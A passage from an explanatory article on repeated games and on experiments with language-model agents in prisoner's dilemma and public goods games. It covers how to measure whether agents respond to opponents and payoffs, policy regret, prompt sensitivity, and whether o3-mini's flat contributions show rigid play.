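# Fixed strategies and responsiveness to outcomes: why some AI agents ignore feedback in repeated games

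## Repeated games and three kinds of play

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what a person gets depends on other people's choices as well as their own. In a repeated game, the same players face such a situation over many rounds, and each can see what happened before. Two firms that set their prices every month play a repeated game, and so do a shopkeeper and a regular customer. In recent years, researchers have put AI agents, mostly large language models, into such games to see how they deal with others over time. Some of these agents act the same way in every round, whatever the other players do and whatever payoffs they themselves receive. This can greatly reduce their payoffs against some opponents, and an observer can easily confuse it with responsive play.

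In each round, every player picks an action and receives a payoff, a number for how much the outcome is worth to that player. The history is the record of past actions and payoffs available to a player when it chooses. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every possible history. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) writes a strategy as a function from both players' actions in the first n − 1 rounds to the probability of cooperating in round n. A strategy therefore covers even histories that never occur. Two players can take identical actions throughout a game and still have different strategies, because they would have responded differently if the opponent had acted differently.

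### Two games

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first ran it as an experiment in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will choose. With the usual payoffs (the player's own first, the opponent's second) the game looks like this:

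| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does: 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Repetition changes the calculation, because the opponent may punish a defection later. If the players know which round is last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so both have reason to defect there, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. To avoid this, many experimenters tell the players only that the game will probably continue.

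The public goods game carries the same conflict over to a group. Each of n players starts the round with an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor m and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. One player's payoff for the round is

payoff = e − c + m × (sum of all contributions) / n

With four players, 10 points each and a multiplier of 2, every contributed point becomes two and is split equally, so the contributor loses half a point while the group gains one. Each player ends the round with 20 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. A single free rider among three full contributors gets 10 + 2 × 30 / 4 = 25, and the other three get 15. Whenever the multiplier m is between 1 and the number of players n, contributing nothing is the best a player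 can do in a single round, but full contribution is best for the group. Punishment is less targeted than in a two-player game, because withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group, not just the free rider. Researchers have tested OpenAI's o3-mini in this game.

### What "fixed" can mean

People may mean different things when they call a strategy fixed. An unconditional strategy has the same action probabilities after every history. Always cooperate and always defect are the simplest examples. A player who tosses a coin in every round also has an unconditional strategy, because the moves vary but don't depend on anything that happens in the game.

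A reactive rule is also fixed, but the actions it produces depend on recent play. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation famous. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then always defects. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported its unexpected success in simulated evolution.

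Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, write each of these strategies as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the round before:

| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | Only opponent defected | Only player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
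| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An unconditional strategy is a row in which all five numbers are equal. The reactive rules differ in how they respond to a defection. Suppose the opponent cooperates in every round except the third. Tit-for-tat defects once, in round 4, and goes back to cooperating. Grim trigger defects from round 4 to the end. Win-stay lose-shift also defects from round 4 to the end, but for a different reason. The 0 it earns in round 3 makes it switch to defection, and it never switches back because defection then earns 5 in every round. Experimenters use scripts like these as opponents for language models because they can then work out what a good response would have been. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*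 (2026) lists thirteen for cooperation games alone, including "gradual", which punishes with longer and longer runs of defection.

A learning rule is a procedure that changes how the player acts as evidence about payoffs or opponents accumulates. In belief learning, one of the two main families, the player estimates what the opponent will do and picks the best response, the action that earns most against that estimate. In fictitious play, the classic version, the player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round. For example, suppose two players each earn a point if they pick the same option, A or B. If the opponent has picked A six times and B twice, the player puts the chance of A at 75 per cent and picks A. If the opponent then picks B every time, the counts are level after four more rounds, and the player switches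 to B after the fifth.

Reinforcement learning needs no estimate of the opponent. The player keeps a score for each of its own actions, adjusts the score by what the action paid, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, study a formula, due to the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, that covers both families. In one simplified form, the score Q of each action changes after every round as follows:

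new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × w × payoff

Here α sets how fast old experience fades, and "payoff" means what the action earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual move. The weight w is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the action it did not take. With δ = 0 only the player's own experience counts, which is simple reinforcement. With δ = 1 the player also credits the untried action with what it would have earned, and the rule becomes a version of fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight. A second formula turns the scores into behaviour:

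probability of action 1 = exp(βQ₁) / (exp(βQ₁) + exp(βQ₂))

β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. When β is very large, the player almost always takes the action with the higher score. When it is zero, the player chooses at random whatever the scores are, so it could track the game perfectly and still behave unconditionally.

A player can also learn without its moves showing it. Suppose a player using fictitious play in the prisoner's dilemma believes that the opponent will cooperate with probability q. Its expected payoff is 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting and 3q from cooperating, so defecting is better for every possible q. The player will therefore defect in every round against every opponent, just like a player who always defects, though its estimate of q keeps changing. Fictitious play treats the opponent's moves as draws from a fixed distribution, so it ignores the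 possibility that cooperating now might bring cooperation later. An experimenter would have to change the payoffs or use another game to distinguish this player from one who always defects.

### Other players' moves and one's own payoffs

An agent can respond to its opponent's moves while ignoring its own payoffs, or the reverse. Tit-for-tat depends only on the opponent's last move, so a tit-for-tat player would keep playing the same way if the experimenter doubled the payoff for mutual defection halfway through a game. A simple reinforcement learner would adjust to the new payoff, even without information that an opponent existed. The two kinds of response are hard to separate in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because a player's four possible payoffs are all different, so each one reveals the opponent's move.

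Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs while holding the described moves constant. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, a lone cooperator got 0, a lone defector got 10 + x, and two defectors got x each, with x raised from 0 to 10. At every value of x from 0 to 9, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 defected if the other player alone had defected in the previous round and otherwise cooperated, so it responded to the other player's move but not to the payoff for defecting. OpenAI's GPT-5 generally became less willing to cooperate after mutual defection as x rose. The prompt announced these payoffs for a single decision, so the comparison does not establish how either model would react to its accumulated earnings, or lack of them, over a long game.

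### Ten rounds by hand

Always defect earns 5 in every round against always cooperate, which makes 50 after ten rounds, and its opponent earns 0. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 only once. From round 2 on, tit-for-tat copies the defection and both players get 1, so the totals are 5 + 9 = 14 for always defect and 0 + 9 = 9 for tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. The table gives the ten-round total of the strategy named at the left against each opponent:

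| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

Always defect does at least as well as every other row against three of the four opponents. It gets 30 points against win-stay lose-shift because that rule returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, and the defector scores 5 points each time it does. Against tit-for-tat, always defect ends 16 points behind steady cooperation, a shortfall that game theorists call regret. It still beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9, so a player who looked only at who was ahead would miss the shortfall.

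Always cooperate and tit-for-tat have the same totals in three columns, and they make the same moves against those three opponents. An observer can tell which of the two strategies a player is using only if the opponent defects.

### A language model as a player

The text a large language model produces depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Playing the game in these experiments does not change the weights, and the model by itself retains nothing from one round to the next. The experimenter's software therefore writes the history into the prompt, the text that the model receives before each choice. When Pal and colleagues had models play each other for ten rounds, each prompt contained the rules, both players' choices and points in every earlier round, and a request for a single letter, L or R. The letters were neutral labels for cooperating and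 defecting.

A model whose weights stay fixed during the game can adjust only in response to the text in its prompt, which is called in-context adaptation. Together, the model and its prompt format are a strategy in the formal sense, because they map a history of play to action probabilities. Fixed weights don't determine which kind of strategy it is. Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its move fifty times in the first round and fifty times after each possible outcome of a previous round. It always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and never otherwise, which is the strategy known as grim trigger. When they added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", the same model defected in all 250 answers.

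A model can also change how it plays during a game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a colleague (2026) used a small reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In one thirty-round game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Its context had grown longer by the time it switched, but its weights had not changed.

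The experimenter decides how much of the game the prompt includes. Das and colleagues showed their model only the ten most recent rounds. The prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) goes back thirty rounds but lists only the choices, so a model must work out its earnings from the payoff rules before it can respond to them. A short record can also hide the difference between opponents. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent always defects or plays tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, however, a model that cooperated once would lose one point in that round, and the opponent would return to cooperating in the next.

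## How to measure whether an agent responds

A model that has cooperated for ten rounds with a cooperative opponent could be following always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, since all four produce the same ten moves. More rounds of mutual cooperation would not distinguish them. For example, the prisoner's dilemma tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) included a program that assigns a probability to each of four strategies its opponent might be using (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger) and updates the probabilities after every move with Bayes' theorem. Suppose all four start at 25 per cent and the opponent cooperates in round 1. That rules out always defect, and the other three rise to a third each. If both players keep cooperating, the three stay at a third however long the game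 lasts. All three strategies would cooperate in every round, so the program can learn more only by defecting.

An agent can also change its behaviour without responding to its opponent. The same tournaments included an "alternator", which cooperates and defects in turn whatever its opponent does. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examined strategies from several models in a four-player game of seven rounds. The selfish strategies almost always defected in the last round, when cooperating could no longer lead others to cooperate in return. An agent that defects for this reason is responding to the round number. To isolate the effect of the opponent, an experimenter has to vary the opponent's moves while keeping the round, the payoffs and the prompt the same.

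### Conditional cooperation rates

The simplest measure compares how often the agent cooperates after its opponent cooperates with how often it cooperates after its opponent defects. Both rates are 100% for an agent that always cooperates, 0% for one that always defects, and about 50% for one that chooses by coin toss. For tit-for-tat, the rates are 100% and 0%. The gap between the two rates is a rough measure of responsiveness.

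One rate alone is not enough to show whether an agent responds. Singh and colleagues scored classical strategies on retaliation, meaning how often a player defects immediately after its opponent does. Tit-for-tat and always-defect both score 100 per cent, although always-defect would have defected whatever its opponent did.

Even the gap between the two rates can fail to show a response. Win-stay lose-shift also responds to its own last move, so if its earlier moves were evenly split between cooperation and defection, both rates are 50 per cent, just as for a coin-tosser. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated a separate rate for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and called the result a strategic fingerprint. This distinguishes win-stay lose-shift from a coin-tosser, because each of its four rates is either 100 per cent or 0.

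Rates taken from ordinary play can also mislead because both players may change over time for unrelated reasons. Suppose two agents each cooperate for ten rounds and then defect for ten, on a fixed schedule. Each cooperates after 90 per cent of the other's cooperative moves and after none of its defections. They look much like tit-for-tat players, though neither responds to anything. Using an opponent that chooses each move by coin toss avoids this problem, because its moves don't depend on the agent or the round.

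The games must also last long enough for an agent to respond to earlier outcomes. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, each game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, so about three quarters of the games ended after the first round, before either player had an outcome to respond to.

### Scripted opponents

With a scripted opponent, the experimenter can choose moves that separate the candidate strategies. Six moves are enough for the five strategies introduced earlier (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

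| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted opponent** | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | C |

The defection in round 2 makes it possible to identify an agent that always cooperates in round 3. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger first differ in round 4. The second defection is needed to distinguish grim trigger from win-stay lose-shift, because the two make the same moves until round 6. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so experimenters have to repeat such a script many times.

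Scripted opponents can also help distinguish learning from following a reactive rule. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses thirteen scripts, including reverse tit-for-tat, which defects in round 1 and then does the opposite of the other player's last move. With the usual payoffs, always defecting against it earns 46 points in ten rounds, while tit-for-tat earns only 19. An agent that learned from its payoffs would defect more as the game went on, whereas one that kept copying its opponent's last move would be highly responsive by the conditional rates but keep earning less than it could by defecting.

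Another approach is to ask the agent what it would do after every possible history instead of having it play the game. Pal and colleagues did this for histories one round long, which takes only five questions. Longer histories require many more, because each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories before round 10. One-round questions are a good substitute only if the agent ignores everything before the last round, and a model that receives the whole history in its prompt might also use earlier rounds.

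### Changing the opponent in mid-game

An experimenter can also replace the opponent's strategy partway through a game and count the rounds until the agent adjusts. The switch must change the moves that the agent sees. An agent that is cooperating can't detect a change from always cooperate to tit-for-tat, because both strategies respond to it by cooperating, so continuing as before isn't a sign of rigidity.

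Singh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. They let unnamed language models play a classical strategy and then replaced it with another, for example a cooperative strategy with a defecting one. They also recruited ten people through an online platform. Each person played an opponent with a fixed strategy, an opponent that switched once, and the best-performing model. The results were as follows:

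| | Rounds to adapt | Cooperation after the switch (%) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People against a fixed strategy | 3.2 ± 0.8 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | 4.12 ± 0.15 |
| People against a switching opponent | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 4.8 | 3.76 ± 0.19 |
| People against a model | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 5.0 | 3.95 ± 0.17 |
| Model against a fixed strategy | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 81.4 ± 3.9 | 4.25 ± 0.12 |
| Model against a switching opponent | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8 ± 4.4 | 4.01 ± 0.15 |

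In Singh and colleagues' table, the model adapted to a switch 1.7 rounds faster than people did. They write in the abstract that models rival or surpass human adaptability, but in the introduction they write that models adapted more slowly than people, with a figure of 24.5 rounds. They also write that people cooperated more than the model in the long run after the switch, but the table shows 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

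The payoffs are also hard to explain. In the paper, a cooperative move earns at most 3 points and a defection at most 5, so a player who cooperates 81.4 per cent of the time can average at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points per round, but the table gives 4.25. Singh and colleagues also state in the paper's checklist that they used no human subjects. This experiment can't settle whether models or people adapt faster.

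The measure of speed is also questionable. Singh and colleagues define it as the number of rounds a player takes to "recover" after the switch, which they describe as a return to the earlier level of cooperation. But if a cooperative opponent starts defecting in every round, the best response is to defect, so a player who returns to cooperating has adapted badly. It would be better to count the rounds until the agent plays a best response to the new strategy and compare them with the same rounds of a game without a switch.

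### Recognising strategies from play

If the games are already over, researchers can try to infer the strategies from the recorded moves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated artificial games using four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift), with and without random errors in 5 per cent of moves. They trained several classifiers on these games to assign each record to one of the strategies. The best, an LSTM (a neural network that processes a sequence step by step), was right about 94 per cent of the time on the games with errors. They then applied it to games played by language models and kept only the cases in which it gave one strategy a probability above 90 per cent.

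A classifier can't distinguish between strategies that produce the same moves. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four strategies equally well. Huynh and colleagues therefore added rules that assign every label consistent with the moves, so one game can count towards several strategies. As a result, the share of "always cooperate" in their results depends partly on how often the opponents defected. The classifier also has no label for an agent that learns. A model that cooperated for five rounds and then defected because its payoffs were low would either be excluded as a low-confidence case or receive the label of whichever fixed strategy fitted best.

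### Changing the payoffs

All these tests vary the opponent, but an experimenter has to vary an agent's own payoffs to find out whether it responds to them. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10 and had models play ten-round games at each scale. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs got smaller, Mistral Large tended to do the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

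This is a weak test of responsiveness because multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves the best choice unchanged. Repetition doesn't alter that. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger and the game continues after each round with probability δ. Write T for the payoff of a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Steady cooperation then earns at least as much as defection if

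δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the usual payoffs, this is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2. If all payoffs are ten times as large, it is 20/40, or 1/2 again. A perfectly rational player would behave the same way at every scale, and so would a player who ignored payoffs.

A change in behaviour is also hard to interpret. In the learning formula described earlier, the chance of choosing an action depends on β times the difference between the two scores. With β = 1 and a difference of 1, the player picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying the payoffs by ten raises this to over 99.9 per cent, and dividing them by ten lowers it to about 52 per cent. The player's preferences stay the same, but it acts on them more or less consistently.

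A stronger test changes which action is best. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player using fictitious play and a player who always defects make identical moves. If the experimenter cuts the payoff of a lone defector from 5 to 2, cooperating becomes the better reply to a cooperator (3 instead of 2), while defecting is still the better reply to a defector. The player using fictitious play would now cooperate whenever it put the chance of its opponent cooperating above one half. The player who always defects would keep defecting and earn one point less than it could in every round against a cooperator.

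### External and policy regret

Regret is a measure of how much an agent lost by not playing differently. Let aₜ be the agent's action in round t, bₜ the opponent's move, and u(aₜ, bₜ) the agent's payoff. External regret, the standard version, compares the agent's total with what the best single action a would have earned against the same opponent moves:

external regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

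This makes sense if the opponent's moves don't depend on the agent's, as when someone bets on the weather. An opponent in a repeated game usually reacts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that the comparison then describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent secretly makes others. They proposed policy regret instead, which lets the opponent react to the alternative. Write bₜ(a) for the move that the opponent would have made in round t if the agent had chosen a in every round:

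policy regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

External regret and policy regret differ greatly over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, where always defecting earns 14 points and always cooperating earns 30. Tit-for-tat cooperates with the defector once, then defects nine times. Cooperating against those same ten moves would have earned only 3 points, so defecting was the best single action and external regret is 0. Policy regret takes into account the cooperation that tit-for-tat would have returned, so it is 30 − 14 = 16.

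An agent that always cooperates earns 30 over ten rounds against tit-for-tat. Defecting against the same ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so the agent's external regret is 20. But tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating if the agent had defected, and neither constant strategy earns more than 30 against it, so policy regret is 0.

| Against tit-for-tat, ten rounds | Points earned | External regret | Policy regret |
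|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that always defects gets a perfect score on external regret, the standard measure, against every opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the better reply to any given move. In the theory of learning algorithms, a player has "no regret" if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so always defect qualifies without learning anything. Arora, Dekel and Tewari wrote that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by learning "how to make its competitors look bad". Policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have responded to different moves. Over T rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns T + 4 points and always cooperating earns 3T, so the defector's policy regret is 2T − 4, or 196 after a hundred rounds.

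Policy regret also depends on which alternatives the experimenter allows. The best possible play against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32. If the experimenter includes that sequence, always cooperate has a policy regret of 2 and always defect has 18.

A low score against one opponent doesn't establish that an agent is responsive either. An agent that always cooperates does well against tit-for-tat without responding to it. Against an opponent that always defects, the same agent earns 0 when it could have earned 10, and against one that always cooperates, it earns 30 when it could have earned 50. An experimenter needs to test the agent against several opponents and know how each would have reacted to other moves. This is easy to work out for a scripted opponent, but if the opponent is another language model, the experimenter has to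 replay the game with the alternative moves, probably many times.

No agent can keep policy regret low against every possible opponent. Arora and colleagues proved this by constructing, for any given player, an opponent that penalises one possible opening move for the rest of the game. Grim trigger is a familiar example. An agent that defects against it in round 1 to test its response can earn at most 14 points over ten rounds, while steady cooperation would have earned 30.

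If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, an agent can do better by holding each action for a block of rounds and judging it by its average payoff, which then includes the effect of the opponent's reaction. Against tit-for-tat, defecting once after a cooperative move earns 5, and returning to cooperation earns 0 at first, so defection looks better when single rounds are compared. In blocks of five rounds, defection earns 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.8, and cooperation earns 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, an average of 2.4.

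Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, constructed a case in which any player with low external regret must have high policy regret, and vice versa. They also proved that this conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that a few different moves by the opponent would change their behaviour only slightly. Tit-for-tat is not stable in this sense, because a single different move by the opponent reverses its next action. The proof therefore does not justify relying on external regret in experiments that use tit-for-tat as an opponent.

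### How much the prompt changes the result

All these measures describe a model together with a particular prompt. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results change when the prompt changes while the game stays the same. It used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and four models. Each model played against tit-for-tat, a random player, always cooperate, always defect and a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition.

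They varied three parts of the prompt. The first was the format of the persona, a short description of the role the model should play. It told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and adjust its strategy, and it came as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. They also described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest changes in the cooperation rate between two copies of the same model, in percentage points, were:

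| Model | Format of the persona | Description of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of its moves with the prose persona and in 23.0 per cent with the bulleted list, and it scored an average of 1.48 fewer points per round with the list. The history format had a statistically significant effect only on GPT-5.2.

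Switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27.1 points across the four scripted opponents, compared with 75.2 points against its own copy. When two copies play each other, a defection by one enters the other's history and can provoke more defections. DeepSeek V3.2's rate changed more against the scripts (10.1 points) than against its copy (1.3 points). An experimenter who used only one type of opponent would misjudge how sensitive these models are to the prompt.

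An earlier paper from the same group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), contains a more extreme case. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table persona than with the prose persona. A player can earn only 3 or 5 points per round against this opponent, so the model must have cooperated in almost every round with one format and defected in almost every round with the other. An observer who used only one format might have concluded that the model was following an unconditional strategy, either always cooperating or always defecting, depending on the format.

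Software can also make an agent appear to follow a fixed strategy. In these experiments, if the program could not read a model's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. A model that often answered in the wrong format would look like a persistent defector, so researchers need to report unreadable answers separately.

The history formats that Ye and colleagues compared all listed every move and payoff. What information the history includes may matter more than how it is formatted. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had models choose routes through a congested network over many rounds, with eight versions of the history. When the prompt gave the models their regret instead of their payoff, they switched routes less and came closer to the equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing route alone. Omitting the other players' choices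 had a similar effect. Less switching meant better play in this game, so how often an agent changes its action is a poor measure of whether it responds well.

Ye and colleagues recommend that, before looking at the results, researchers choose the alternative prompts and decide how much variation to allow for a claim. By their standard, a claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is "implementation-sensitive", because changing only the layout of the persona can overturn it.

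## Experiments in which models kept to one course

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public goods game for fifteen rounds and sorted the models by how their contributions changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at two of its settings, kept giving about half of its tokens, and they described this behaviour as rigid rule-following. The evidence for that description is mixed, because in the game they quote at length, o3-mini's partners never changed their behaviour either.

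### Ten tokens a round

Seven agents played each game. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and put some of them into its group's pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Every agent also got another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward raised another member's payoff by one, and each token spent on a punishment lowered it by three. Agents kept whatever they did not spend.

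If every agent contributes c tokens and nobody uses sanctions, each ends the round with

20 − c + 1.6c + 20 = 40 + 0.6c

Each agent ends up with 40 tokens if nobody contributes, 46 if everybody gives 10, and 52 if everybody gives 20. But in a group of seven, an agent gets back only 1.6 / 7 = 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, a net loss of 0.77.

Before each decision, the agents saw the rules, all the other agents' choices and payoffs, and a record of their own last five rounds, including their written reasons. The software gave the other agents new identifying numbers every round, so an agent could track the group but not any one partner. The prompt asked for the best strategy but included no goal.

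Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns in contributions over time: they rose, fell, stayed flat or swung up and down. The low, medium and high settings for o3-mini control how much it reasons before it answers.

| Model | Mean contribution | Mean payoff per round | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 99.6 | Rising |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 58.9 | Rising |
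| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 | 98.5 | Rising |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 97.5 | Rising |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 43.71 | 42.9 | Flat |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 41.47 | 100.0 | Flat |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 28.0 | Falling |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 47.6 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, high | 12.57 | 36.95 | 70.5 | Unstable |

Because of the expense, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each played only one game. The other rows are averages of five games. One game isn't enough to show that more reasoning makes o3-mini unstable.

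### Was o3-mini rigid?

The agent that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote, o3-mini at medium effort, gave exactly 10 tokens in all fifteen rounds and explained each choice in nearly the same words. All six of its partners also gave 10 tokens every time, and nobody rewarded or punished anyone. An agent that copied the average contribution of the others would have made the same fifteen choices, so these rounds don't test their claim that the agent gave 10 tokens whatever the group environment. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma are ambiguous in the same way, because several strategies fit the record equally well.

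The partners were probably so steady because they were copies of the same model. The paper reports its results model by model, which implies that each group consisted of seven copies of one model, though it never states this. If o3-mini tends to open with half its tokens, all seven copies start at 10 and each sees the others do the same.

Staying at 10 was also defensible for each agent. Dropping to zero would have saved 7.7 tokens, but half a punishment token from each of the six partners would have cost 9. In round 7, the agent mentioned the risk of sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also note that in round 15 it did not consider the end of the game. The prompts they print include the current round number but not the total number of rounds, so the agent could not have known that the game was about to end.

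Other results do suggest that o3-mini was rigid. Groups of other models were probably also made up of copies of one model, yet most of them did not settle at their opening contributions. o3-mini could have tried giving more, as a Llama 3.3 70B agent did after also starting at 10 tokens. By round 3 the Llama agent's partners were gradually giving more, and it raised its contribution to 18, partly to "test the group's willingness to contribute even more". It reached 20 by round 6.

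The payoffs also show that agents in some o3-mini games punished each other often. At medium effort, the average contribution was 11.07 tokens, so without sanctions agents would have earned an average of 40 + 0.6 × 11.07 = 46.64 tokens per round, but they earned 41.47. Rewards can't explain the difference, because each one costs the giver one token and gives the recipient one token. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the missing 5.17 tokens correspond to about 1.3 punishments per agent per round. The same calculation gives about 0.5 at low effort. The average contribution barely changed, even though agents in some of these games lost many tokens to punishment.

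An average can stay steady while some contributions rise and others fall. At medium effort, about one in nine contributions was 15 tokens or more, so some agents did give more than the usual 10. Determining whether punished agents gave more in the next round would require individual agents' records.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave for their contributions. It found that 27.6 per cent of explanations from the flat groups appealed to higher payoffs, compared with 84.5 per cent from the rising groups. For decisions about punishments and rewards, it found that 32.6 per cent of explanations from the flat groups expressed a preference for leaving things as they were, compared with 3.6 per cent from the rising groups. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice, but these figures are consistent with agents in the flat groups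 paying little attention to their earnings. However, the agents had not been told to earn as much as possible.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether their results held up under other payoffs and a differently worded prompt, but only for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini. They did not run a direct test, which would place one o3-mini agent among six scripted players whose contributions rise in some games and fall in others.

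o1-mini responded most clearly to payoffs, and its contributions fell. One agent joined the group with sanctions in round 1, gave 10 tokens, and finished the round at about −10.7 because the others punished it. It moved to the group without sanctions, gave nothing, and was still citing that first loss as its reason in round 6. Its strategy changed with its own experience, as a learning rule requires. Yet the o1-mini agents, which learned to free-ride, averaged 39.83 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 that agents get if nobody contributes or sanctions. o3-mini averaged more at both settings where its contributions barely changed.

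### Twenty-five models against many opponents

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games, and here the opponents did vary. Ten of the games concern cooperation. They include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, mostly over ten rounds, with the full history in the prompt. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after it had defected, and sorted the models into four main types:

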